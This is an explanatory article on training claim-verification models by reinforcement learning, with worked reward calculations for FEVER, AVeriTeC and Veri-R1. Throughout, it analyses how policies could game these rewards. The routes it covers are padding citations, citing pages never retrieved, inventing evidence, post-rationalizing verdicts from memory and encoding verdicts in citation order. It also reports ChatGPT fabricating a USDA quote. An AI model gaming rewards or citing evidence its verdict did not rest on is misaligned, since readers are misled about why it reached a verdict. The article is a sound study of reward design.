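# Rewarding Verdicts and Evidence Together in Claim Verification, and How Correct Verdicts Can Rest on Unfaithful Evidence

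## Claim verification, its joint scores and training by reward

Claim verification, also known as fact verification or automated fact-checking, is the task of deciding whether a set of sources supports a statement and identifying the passages that justify the decision. The system gives a verdict, usually supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI), and the passages it offers for that verdict are its cited evidence. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained language models for this task by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and a numerical reward determines which become more likely in future. The reward usually adds points for the right verdict to points for the right citations. The designers want verdicts based on evidence, but adding the two scores does not guarantee this. A model can base its verdict on one thing and cite another, and it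 can earn citation points with passages that it padded, invented or never used.

Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2021), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, give the example claim that Claire Danes is married to an actor from England. A system checking this against Wikipedia might begin by searching for Danes. A sentence on her page identifies her husband as the actor Hugh Dancy but doesn't give his nationality. A search for Dancy then finds a sentence describing him as an English actor and model. The system answers "supported" and cites both sentences, because neither is enough on its own. Human annotators had already recorded the same verdict, called the gold label, and the same two sentences, called the gold evidence.

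The claim comes from a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced in *FEVER*. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them, and other annotators labelled them. Some labels took judgment. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not rule out the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators had instructions to answer NEI for that claim unless they found something more explicit.

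Having to search makes the task much harder. In the older task of natural language inference, the model receives the passage with the statement and only has to judge how the two relate. For claims, He, Qian and colleagues call this "offline" verification, and they call it "online" verification when the model must find the passages itself (*Veri-R1*, 2025). In Thorne and colleagues' baseline, the classifier labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly when given the gold sentences, but only 52.09% when the system had to find its own. Most of the difficulty was in the search. The five documents the system retrieved contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed any, and the five sentences it then selected were sufficient for only 44.22%.

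### Why evidence came to count, and the FEVER score

Earlier systems often returned only a label, which gave readers no evidence to check. For example, models classified the 12,800 claims in a 2017 dataset, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, using their wording and information about the speaker, without consulting any source. A correct label is also weak evidence that a system can verify claims, because a random guess among three labels is right a third of the time and a claim's wording can sometimes give its label away. Thorne and colleagues therefore required systems to return the evidence sentences as well. Their baseline's test accuracy was 50.91% when they scored only the label and 31.87% when they also required correct evidence for supported and refuted claims.

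Not all of that 19-point gap comes from lucky guesses. The team examined 961 predictions that had failed on label or evidence, and 274 of them had the right label but evidence that did not pass. In 210 cases, however, the system had found new evidence that the annotators had not recorded. In a separate check, ordinary annotators had recorded only 72.36% of the evidence that expert annotators found with no suggested time limit. A mismatch with the gold evidence can therefore mean either that the system cited the wrong evidence or that the annotators missed valid evidence.

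The stricter of the two measures became the FEVER score, which ranked the entries in a public competition that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. The score is a form of joint accuracy, the share of claims on which verdict and evidence are both correct. A system earns a point for a claim if its verdict matches the gold label and, for supported and refuted claims, its cited evidence contains at least one complete set of gold sentences. Claims whose gold label is NEI need no evidence, so a system that always answers NEI scores 33.33% on the balanced test set.

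Under this definition, systems lose no points for citing irrelevant sentences alongside the right ones. This mattered in the competition, as the results in the table below show. Precision is the share of cited sentences that were gold evidence, and recall is the share of claims for which a system cited a complete set of gold evidence. All figures are percentages.

| Rank | Entry | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
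|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| 2 | UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| 4 | Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| 18 | Entry without a system description | 23.75 | 86.07 | 33.33 | 28.67 |
| 20 | Baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

UCL came second although nearly four in five of its cited sentences were not gold evidence. Papelo, whose citations were almost all gold, came fourth because it had a complete set of evidence for only half the claims. Padding (citing many irrelevant items so that the relevant ones are sure to be among them) does not lower this score.

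The eighteenth entry is odder. It had the highest recall, 86.07%, but a label accuracy of exactly 33.33%, which is what a system gets by giving every claim the same label. If that label was supported or refuted, the expected FEVER score is 86.07% of 33.33, or 28.69, and the entry scored 28.67. The figures fit a system that found the evidence very well but did not use it to choose a verdict. It still finished above the baseline. The FEVER score requires the right label and the right sentences for the same claim, but not that the sentences led to the label.

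### The AVeriTeC score

Exact matching of sentences works when everyone searches the same copy of Wikipedia. It breaks down on the open web, where many pages carry the same fact in different words. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, met this problem with a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its gold evidence consists of question-and-answer pairs with web sources, and it adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. To compare a system's pairs with the gold pairs they used METEOR, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching:

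$$u=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(s_{\pi(j)},\,g_j\big)$$

Here $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are the gold pairs, $s_1,s_2,\dots$ the pairs the system submitted, and $f$ the METEOR similarity of two pairs. The matching $\pi$ assigns each gold pair a different submitted pair, and an unmatched gold pair adds 0. The AVeriTeC score counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the gold label and $u$ is at least 0.25. Suppose a claim has three gold pairs, and the system's answers match two of them at 0.5 and 0.3 and miss the third. Then $u$ is 0.8/3, about 0.27, so the evidence passes even though one gold pair is missing. The score again does not measure precision, because its designers did not want to penalise additional relevant questions, but only the first ten submitted pairs count.

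The cutoff that a system has to reach is questionable, because annotators fell below it when compared with each other. Two sets of annotators worked independently on the same 100 claims, and their question-and-answer pairs scored an average of 0.22 against each other. Often they had asked different questions about the same point. To establish how much South Africans drink, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the litres per person.

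The automatic score followed evidence quality only loosely in a 2024 competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The winner scored 63% and the baseline 11%. When the organisers submitted two extra copies of each question, the baseline's evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. People also rated how well the submitted evidence covered the gold evidence, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.005 with the automatic score, which is effectively zero. One submission scored highly because its wording was similar to the gold evidence, even though it gave different numbers that contradicted that evidence.

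For the next round, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced word overlap with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge splits the gold evidence into single facts and counts how many the submitted evidence supports; the share must exceed 0.5. Correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to about 0.40. The ranking of the systems also changed. On the 2025 test set, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), EFC had the highest score of five systems under the old measure, 0.49, and the lowest under the new one, 0.20. AIC CTU scored 0.41 under the old measure and won with 0.33 under the new one.

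The improvement did not carry over to every kind of claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar judge, with a cutoff of 0.3, to claims that combine text and images. The judge's correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31 overall and 0.06 for the winning system, which had submitted text without images. A joint score therefore depends both on the evidence a system finds and, to a large degree, on who or what compares it with the gold evidence.

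### Training by a computed reward

Reinforcement learning turns such measurements into a training signal. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next output, whether a search query, a line of reasoning or a final answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a claim, including its searches, reasoning, verdict and citations. A program computes a reward for each rollout. The simplest rule, which appears in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 to any other. Training makes the outputs in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable, so the policy can learn to search without being shown how.

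What counts as well rewarded depends on the competition. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same question and compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$, called the advantage, applies to every token the policy generated in rollout $i$. Training raises the probability of those tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

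Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, used GRPO for claim verification with eight rollouts per claim. Suppose six of eight rollouts on the Claire Danes claim correctly answer "supported" and two answer "refuted", and the reward depends only on the verdict, with 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. All six correct rollouts get the same advantage, although one may have found both sentences and another may have cited a page about somebody else. *OpenFC* (2026) criticizes verdict-only rewards for this reason.

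Dividing by the standard deviation can make matters worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. If only one of eight rollouts gets the verdict right, its advantage is +2.65, more than four times what each correct rollout received before. On a hard claim, that rollout may well be a guess, yet all of it is strongly reinforced, including its searches and citations. If all eight receive the same reward, the differences from the mean are zero and the model learns nothing from the claim.

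The usual remedy is to give the reward two parts, a label term that depends on whether the verdict matches the gold label and an evidence term that scores the cited evidence. For the evidence term, Yang and colleagues use the METEOR match between the system's question-and-answer pairs and the gold pairs. Rollouts with equal verdicts then differ in reward, and the better-documented one should receive more. But the formula uses only the total, and training will raise that total in any way the scoring rule allows. Over thousands of updates, a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that slightly distorted a competition ranking, such as credit for duplicates or for similar wording.

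### Verdicts, citations, faithfulness and fabrication

Joint scores and most of the rewards modelled on them are computed from the finished answer, which is a label with passages attached. A verdict is correct if it matches the gold label, so a system that answers "supported" to the Claire Danes claim is correct even if it never opened a page.

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement it is attached to, which anyone can check by reading the two. The organisers of the 2024 AVeriTeC competition did this by hand for the four best systems, reading 20 answers from each that an automatic test had failed to confirm. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the cited documents supported all 20 of the winner's answers, and 19, 17 and 12 of the other three systems' answers.

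Evidence is faithful if the system's verdict depended on the evidence it cites. Suppose a model learned in its original training that Danes is married to an Englishman. It reaches the verdict "supported" immediately, then searches for two sentences that fit and cites them. The verdict and both citations are correct, so the answer earns the FEVER point. Yet the verdict would have been the same if the search had returned nothing. This is post-rationalization, and readers cannot detect it from the answer. Some entries in the 2024 competition were built to work in a similar order, with a language model writing the answers before the system looked for a document to back them.

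Cao and colleagues could not tell whether the top systems' question-and-answer pairs came from retrieved pages or from the models' memory. They split the test claims at January 2025, when the training data of the winner's model ended. If the winner had relied on memory, it should have done worse on the later claims, but it scored 0.73 on them and 0.53 on the earlier ones. This is weak evidence against memory as the main source, because only 22 of the 352 claims were recent and the organisers suspect that recent events are easier to look up. An average score also cannot show what any single verdict depended on.

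Fabricated evidence is cited text, a source or a search result that does not exist or that the system never retrieved. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a case when testing ChatGPT, without a search tool, on a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens. It gave the correct verdict, "supported", and quoted a statement by the US Department of Agriculture with exact percentages. The department had made no such statement, and the gold evidence consisted of several question-and-answer pairs and a calculation. They acknowledge that their metric cannot detect made-up answers, because it compares an answer's text only with the gold evidence, not with the source the answer names.

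## What a multi-part reward pays for, worked through with numbers

Veri-R1, the training method of He and colleagues, uses a reward that adds a label term, an evidence term and a point for correct formatting. They give the whole formula, so we can calculate the reward for any answer, including undesirable ones. The totals below show which rollouts training would favour if a policy produced them, but only experiments can show whether policies do. Despite the weaknesses described below, training with this reward raised joint accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

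### The Veri-R1 formula

The policy may search up to three times, and each search returns three short entries from a fixed collection of documents. It then gives a verdict and lists the identifiers of the entries it cites. In slightly condensed notation, the reward is

$$R = 2\,c\,w+\frac{|E\cap G|}{|E\cup G|}+F$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise, $E$ is the set of cited items, and $G$ is the set of gold items. $F$ is 1 if the transcript follows the format rules and 0 otherwise. One of these rules forbids the policy from writing its own search results.

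The middle fraction, the evidence term, is the number of gold items the policy cites divided by the number of items that are gold, cited, or both. It reaches 1 only when the policy cites all the gold evidence and nothing else. Each irrelevant citation lowers it, whereas the FEVER and AVeriTeC scores have no such deduction.

The factor $w$ is an evidence gate, a rule that withholds some or all of the label term unless the policy cites enough gold evidence. It depends on the share of gold items cited, $h=|E\cap G|/|G|$:

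$$w=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the gold label is NEI, or if } h=1\\ 0.5 & \text{if the gold label is supported or refuted and } 0.5<h<1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

He and colleagues added the gate because a policy can reach the right label by a shortcut, such as answering "supported" after checking only one part of a claim. They chose to give half credit for citing more than 50% of the gold evidence so that rewards would not be too rare. This threshold is still strict for short claims. The Claire Danes claim has two gold sentences, so a rollout that answers "supported" and cites one of them has exactly half the evidence. It gets no label points and earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.50.

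NEI claims are exempt from the gate because they often have no explicit gold evidence, or only partly relevant facts, so there is no definite set of passages for the policy to find. A correct NEI verdict therefore earns its full two points whatever the rollout cites.

### Six answers to the same claim

Suppose a supported claim has three gold items, and the policy has used all three searches and retrieved nine different entries, including the three gold items. The table gives the reward for six possible answers, all correctly formatted, and the total each would earn if $w$ were always 1.

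| Answer | Label term after the gate | Evidence term | Format | Total | Total without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, exactly the three gold items | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Right verdict, three gold and six irrelevant items | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Right verdict, two gold items | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Right verdict, one gold item | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
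| Right verdict, no evidence | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Wrong verdict, exactly the three gold items | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without the gate, a policy can get three quarters of the maximum reward for a correct verdict with no evidence. The gate cuts the reward for that answer from 3.00 to 1.00, which is less than the reward for a wrong verdict with perfect citations. The gate therefore works against lucky guesses, as He and colleagues intended.

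The gate also has the side effect of favoring padded citations. Without it, a rollout that cites two gold items and nothing else scores 3.67, while one that cites everything it retrieved scores 3.33. With the gate, the padded rollout scores higher, because the selective one loses a point for the missing gold item and the padded one loses nothing. A reader might well prefer the two relevant passages to nine of which six are useless.

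### Why padding always beats partial citation

The reversal does not depend on the numbers in this example. Suppose a rollout gives the right verdict on a supported or refuted claim with $g$ gold items, and cites $k$ of them together with $m$ irrelevant ones. Its reward is

$$R=2w+\frac{k}{g+m}+1$$

If any gold item is missing, $k$ is smaller than $g$, so the fraction is below 1 and $w$ is at most 0.5. The total is then below 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If no gold item is missing, $w$ is 1 and the fraction is above 0, so the total is above 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Full coverage with any amount of padding therefore scores higher than any partial citation. Without the gate, a padded answer with full coverage would outscore a clean partial answer only if the padding were small. In the three-item example, full coverage with one irrelevant item scores 3.75, against 3.67 for a clean two-item answer, but a second irrelevant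 item lowers the score to 3.60.

Padding is more attractive when a policy is uncertain which of its passages are gold, as it often will be. Suppose it has identified two of the three gold items and cites the most likely candidate among the other seven entries as the third. If that candidate is gold, the policy earns 4.00. If not, it earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.50 for two gold items and one irrelevant one. Citing all nine entries guarantees 3.33, so citing three has the higher expected reward only if the candidate has more than a 56% chance of being gold. Without the gate, a wrong choice would still earn 3.50, so citing three items would always be better than citing nine.

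Two things limit the effect. Padding cannot add a passage that no search returned, so the policy still has to search well. Citing exactly the gold items also still scores highest, so a policy that can recognise them gains by leaving out the rest.

### The same answers in a GRPO group

GRPO converts these totals into advantages by comparing rollouts on the same claim. For example, four rollouts might all give the right verdict, but one cites exactly the gold items, one adds extra items to them, one cites two of the three gold items, and one cites nothing. Their rewards have a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.115.

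| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact citation | 4.00 | +1.12 | +1.34 |
| Padded citation | 3.33 | +0.52 | −0.45 |
| Two of three | 2.67 | −0.07 | +0.45 |
| No evidence | 1.00 | −1.57 | −1.34 |

With the gate, training makes the padded rollout more probable and the selective one slightly less probable. Without the gate, both changes reverse direction. Rewarding the padded rollout also reinforces the searches and reasoning that came with the padding.

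Whether training encourages padding depends on which rollouts the policy produces. Early in training, it may never cite exactly. If the exact rollout in the group above is replaced by one that cites a single gold item, the padded rollout becomes the best of the four and its advantage rises to +1.31. Later, if half the rollouts in a group cite exactly and the other half pad, the exact ones get +1 and the padded ones −1. These values would be the same with one item of padding instead of six, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. The formula thus pushes a policy towards padding while it still misses evidence, and away from padding once some of its rollouts cite exactly. A policy that rarely cites exactly may keep padding for a long time.

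### When the search finds nothing

The exemption for NEI favors that verdict when a search fails. Suppose the policy has found no gold evidence. If it answers "supported" or "refuted", the gate removes the label term even when the answer is right. If it answers NEI, its expected label term is $2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the gold label is NEI. For the same citations, the evidence and format terms do not depend on the verdict, so NEI has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. At $p=0.05$, the expected reward is 1.10 for NEI and 1.00 for either other verdict.

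In practice, it is uncertain whether the policy's passages are gold. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 90% to "supported" and 10% to NEI. Ignoring half credit, answering "supported" has a higher expected reward than answering NEI only if the chance that the policy has cited all the gold evidence is above one in nine.

Some of this is appropriate, because a system should be ready to answer NEI when its searches have failed. But NEI earns the same label points after no search as after three. If the evidence term counts as 0 throughout, a policy that always answers NEI and cites nothing would average 1.67 on a balanced set of claims, earning 3.00 on a third of them and 1.00 on the rest. A policy that always answers "supported" and cites nothing would average 1.00, but without the gate the two policies would have the same average.

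GRPO may not correct this habit on the hardest claims. If a claim is supported but none of its rollouts found any gold evidence, they all earn 1.00, whatever their verdicts. Every advantage is zero, so training on that claim does not discourage NEI. Meanwhile, NEI still earns a reward on claims whose gold label is NEI. Training discourages NEI through claims on which some rollouts succeed, since the right verdict with full coverage always earns more than 3 and NEI on the same claim earns at most 2.

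*EchoSpec* (2026) examines the opposite incentive in Search-R1, a method that trains question-answering agents to search and rewards only an exact match with the reference answer. All its training questions have answers, so saying "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess. After training, a model declined to answer 3–14% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, compared with 47% before training. The drop took no more than 100 training steps. This shows how quickly the scoring of a non-answer can change how often a model gives one, but the result is about abstaining from questions and doesn't prove that Veri-R1 policies overuse NEI.

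### Different routes to the same answer

Two rollouts on the Claire Danes claim can both answer "supported" and cite the two gold sentences, even if one based its verdict on those sentences and the other post-rationalized. Their values of $c$, $w$, the evidence term and $F$ are identical, so both earn 4.00 and get the same advantage. A reward computed only from the verdict and the citations cannot distinguish the use of evidence from post-rationalization, whatever its weights, because both can produce the same answer.

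*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers must measure outcome success and evidence use separately. Adding a quantity to the reward helps only if it differs between the two routes. *OpenFC*, for example, adds up to 0.15 points for economical use of search tools, but a policy can search economically for evidence it never uses. By contrast, *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward that compares the probability of the policy's next step when the retrieved evidence is visible with its probability when the evidence is masked. Computing this reward requires extra runs of the model because the final answer does not contain the necessary information.

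A defender of the gate might reply that the reward can encourage the use of evidence without observing it. To earn full marks, the policy has to find the gold evidence and put it in its own context, and reading that evidence is then presumably the easiest way to get the verdict right. Rollouts that use the evidence would succeed more often, so training would favour them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for reasoning problems. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that incorrect reasoning does. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected advantages in a large group approach

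$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning and }\ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more common, although the reward depends only on the answer. Wen and colleagues take that inequality as an assumption, on the grounds that pretraining gives models strong logical habits. They acknowledge that faulty reasoning often reaches a right answer by coincidence, so they assume only that correct reasoning succeeds more often.

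The algebra carries over to claims if $\alpha$ is the success rate of rollouts that take their verdict from the evidence and $\beta$ that of rollouts that decide from memory and then add citations. The reward favors whichever kind has the higher rate. Suppose both kinds find and cite all the gold evidence 60% of the time, and reading it gives the right verdict 85% of the time. Then $\alpha$ is 0.51. If memory is right on 90% of claims about famous people, $\beta$ is 0.54, and post-rationalization succeeds slightly more often. If memory is right on only half of the claims about obscure people, $\beta$ is 0.30, and reading succeeds much more often. With the two kinds equally common, the expected advantage of reading is −0.03 on the famous claims and +0.21 on the obscure ones.

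The reply is therefore sound for claims that the model could not have answered from memory, but weak for the rest. This matters for standard datasets such as FEVER, whose claims Thorne and colleagues drew from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, text that a language model can probably recall. Memory can also make the search easier. A policy that has memorized that Danes's husband is Hugh Dancy can look up his page at once, while one relying on evidence must first find his name on hers.

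The gate lowers the success rate of blind guessing, because a guess without gold citations no longer earns label points. But it does not lower $\beta$ for a policy that already has the answer and then finds the right citations.

Two papers report on agents whose reward had no evidence term. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that medical agents rewarded only for outcomes could retrieve evidence and then ignore it, guessing from memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared three search agents trained to give correct answers with the model from which all three started. They copied four words of a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and checked whether its citation moved there. On one set of questions, the citation moved for 14.0% of the original model's cited sentences and for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the trained agents'. With their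 sample sizes, they could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so the results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. None of these agents had to cite gold evidence to earn its reward, so the defender's reply remains partly untested.

### When a gap in the reward counts as reward hacking

Padding and post-rationalization are candidates for what the literature calls reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call the stand-in a proxy. Their formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that policy $\pi$ earns under two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

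$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A change can improve the score on one measure and worsen it on the other. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

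Applying this to claim verification requires specifying the true reward. Suppose it counts only correct verdicts that depended on the cited evidence. One policy always post-rationalizes but cites exactly the gold evidence, and another always reasons from the evidence but omits one gold item in three. Veri-R1's formula gives the first policy 4.00 and the second 2.67, while the true reward ranks the second higher, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The case of padding is less clear, because an auditor who wants every relevant passage might accept six useless ones, and the gated reward would then rank the policies correctly.

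Hackability is also a very easy condition to meet. Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove that, if all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. They describe their definition as conservative, and it ignores whether training would ever reach the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition intended to capture realistic cases, in which a proxy starts out correlated with the true reward, but optimizing it breaks the correlation and leaves the policy worse, by the true reward, than the one it started from. Arithmetic on a formula can establish hackability in the 2022 sense, but the later definition requires measuring the true reward before and after training, which is difficult for evidence faithfulness.

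### Citations that encode the verdict

One way to force a verdict to depend on the citations is to have one model select the evidence and another give the verdict from that selection alone. Researchers working on text classifiers tried this design well before the current search agents, and found that the selected text can encode the answer in ways no reader would notice.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example. A selector picks words from a text, a predictor classifies the text from those words alone, and training rewards both for accuracy. If the selector can work out the label itself, it could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then classify every text correctly from the word's position. The selection would be as short as possible, but the word wouldn't explain the label. On a review complaining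 that a beer looked like swamp water, one such system selected only ". looks", "no" and "no". The proposed remedy adds a third model that tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training penalizes the selector when this model does well, which pushes the selector to include the words that matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call selections of this kind Trojan explanations and looked for them in existing systems. They trained a classifier on the positions of the words a system had selected, but not the words themselves. For one system, the classifier recovered the verdict on 69.11% of film reviews, where chance is 50%. For another, which trained its selector and predictor separately, it recovered 54.23%. They note that this shows the positions carried information about the verdict, but does not prove that the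 predictors used it.

They also describe a subtler failure, the dominant selector, in which the selector bases its decision on one passage but gives the predictor a different one that will lead it to the same decision. This is post-rationalization divided between two models. The predictor's verdict depends entirely on the cited text, as faithfulness seems to require, but the selector had already made the decision from the other passage.

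Gold evidence makes such codes harder to use, because a selector loses points for citing arbitrary passages, but it does not rule them out. In the three-item example, a selector could add one irrelevant item to signal "refuted" and none to signal "supported", losing 0.25 points on each refuted claim. It could also signal the verdict through the order of its citations without losing any points, since Veri-R1's evidence term treats them as a set. The risk arises if a designer adds a separate predictor and trains it together with the selector. Veri-R1 uses a single model, so there is no second model to signal to.

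Jacovi and Goldberg propose openly reversing the order, so that the model reaches a verdict from the full text and then selects supporting passages. A check confirms that those passages alone lead to the same verdict. This shows readers that the evidence is sufficient to support the verdict, which is useful to know, but not that the model needed it.

### Matching by identifier and matching by wording

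Whether invented evidence can earn any reward depends on how gold evidence is identified. Veri-R1 does this by comparing identifiers. A made-up passage has no identifier in the gold set, so citing it increases the denominator of the evidence term but not the numerator. Adding an invented item to two gold items lowers the evidence term from 2/3 to 2/4.

A smaller gap is that the formula compares the cited identifiers only with the gold set, not with the entries that the searches returned. Some identifiers in He and colleagues' examples are page titles, such as "Jennifer Garner". A policy that had learned the naming scheme could cite a page it never opened and earn full credit if the page was gold. The instructions tell the policy to cite only identifiers that a search supplied, but no term in the reward enforces this. A policy that breaks the rule against writing its own search results loses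 only the single format point. A rollout that broke this rule but cited all three gold items exactly would earn 3.00, more than the 2.67 for one that followed the rule but missed an item.

Rewards based on wording have a larger gap. Yang and colleagues divide their METEOR match by the number of gold pairs, so adding pairs, up to their limit of five questions, doesn't lower the score. Suppose a claim has three gold pairs, and a rollout answers two of them from real pages with a similarity of 0.5 each and finds nothing for the third. Its evidence score is 1.0/3, or 0.33. If it invents an answer to the third question that shares some words with the gold answer, at a similarity of 0.3, the score rises to 1.3/3, or 0.43. An identical answer from a real source would give the same score.

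Inventing an answer can also take less work than producing a true one, since a model that has seen many gold pairs can imitate their style without searching. But matching by identifier is no substitute on the open web, because it would reject every page except the recorded ones.

### Valid evidence that annotators missed

Rejecting valid evidence is a problem even within Wikipedia. FEVER's instructions advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, which helps explain why they missed some of the evidence that experts found. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in. Thorne and colleagues accepted that their precision measure would penalise systems for finding such sentences and recommended having people check the apparent errors later.

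Thorne and colleagues report that volunteers and organisers did some of this checking after the 2018 competition. They re-examined 618 claims and found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled supported or refuted. They also found 87 NEI claims that should have been labelled supported or refuted. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so missing evidence and wrong labels are probably less common in the whole dataset.

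Under Veri-R1's formula, errors of this kind can sharply reduce the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the gold evidence for the Akshay Kumar claim is a single sentence and a rollout cites a different one that proves the claim just as well. Its share of gold evidence is zero, so the gate removes the label term and the total is 1.00, the same as for citing nothing. Without the gate, it would have earned 3.00. A rollout that cites the gold sentence but wrongly answers "refuted" earns 2.00. Citing both sentences is safest and earns 3.50, so gaps in the gold evidence are a further reason to pad. Claims mislabelled as NEI also discourage correct verdicts. A policy that finds the evidence the annotators missed and correctly answers "supported" earns 1.00, while one that gives up and answers NEI earns 3.00.

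He and colleagues reduced the problem by filtering their data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the claims and sufficient information, and kept only the claims for which it reproduced both the gold label and the gold evidence exactly, about 70% of the total. This removes many doubtful annotations, but it cannot identify valid passages elsewhere in the collection, because GPT-4o worked only from the material it received.

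The share of evidence mismatches that come from the annotations, rather than from wrong evidence, depends on the system. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined low evidence scores for their AVeriTeC baseline, they found that wrong evidence was a much more frequent cause than equivalent evidence in different words. A low evidence term is therefore usually correct for a weak policy. As a policy improves and finds more routes to the right verdict, a larger share of its penalties will be mistakes.

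Enlarging the gold set would not solve this, because if all 34 extra sentences about Akshay Kumar were added, the gate would require every one of them for full credit. The alternatives have to remain separate, as in the FEVER score, which accepts any one complete set. For matching by wording, Schlichtkrull and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the submitted evidence with each recorded set and keeping the best result. That would reward different lines of inquiry equally, as long as someone had recorded them.

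## Training experiments that score citations against annotated evidence

Training experiments show which of these answers policies learn to give. The rewards in Veri-R1 and ProFact (Yang and colleagues) include a term based on the evidence annotators recorded. OpenFC has no evidence term, so its results indicate how well a policy can perform when training scores the verdict but not the citations.

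### Veri-R1's models, data and results

He and colleagues trained two small open models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. They took the training claims from FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes Wikipedia tables as well as sentences, and EX-FEVER, whose claims combine facts from several pages. They sampled 3,000 claims per verdict from each dataset, added rarer kinds of FEVEROUS claims, and applied the GPT-4o filter. The models could make at most three searches per claim in both training and testing.

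Two of the five test sets contained held-out claims from the training datasets. The others were FEVER, HOVER (claims that need two Wikipedia passages) and SciFact (scientific claims checked against research abstracts). Each test set had equal numbers of claims for each verdict. He and colleagues report three measures. Label accuracy counts correct verdicts. Verification accuracy also requires all the gold evidence but allows extra citations, while joint accuracy allows no extra citations. The table gives percentages before and after training.

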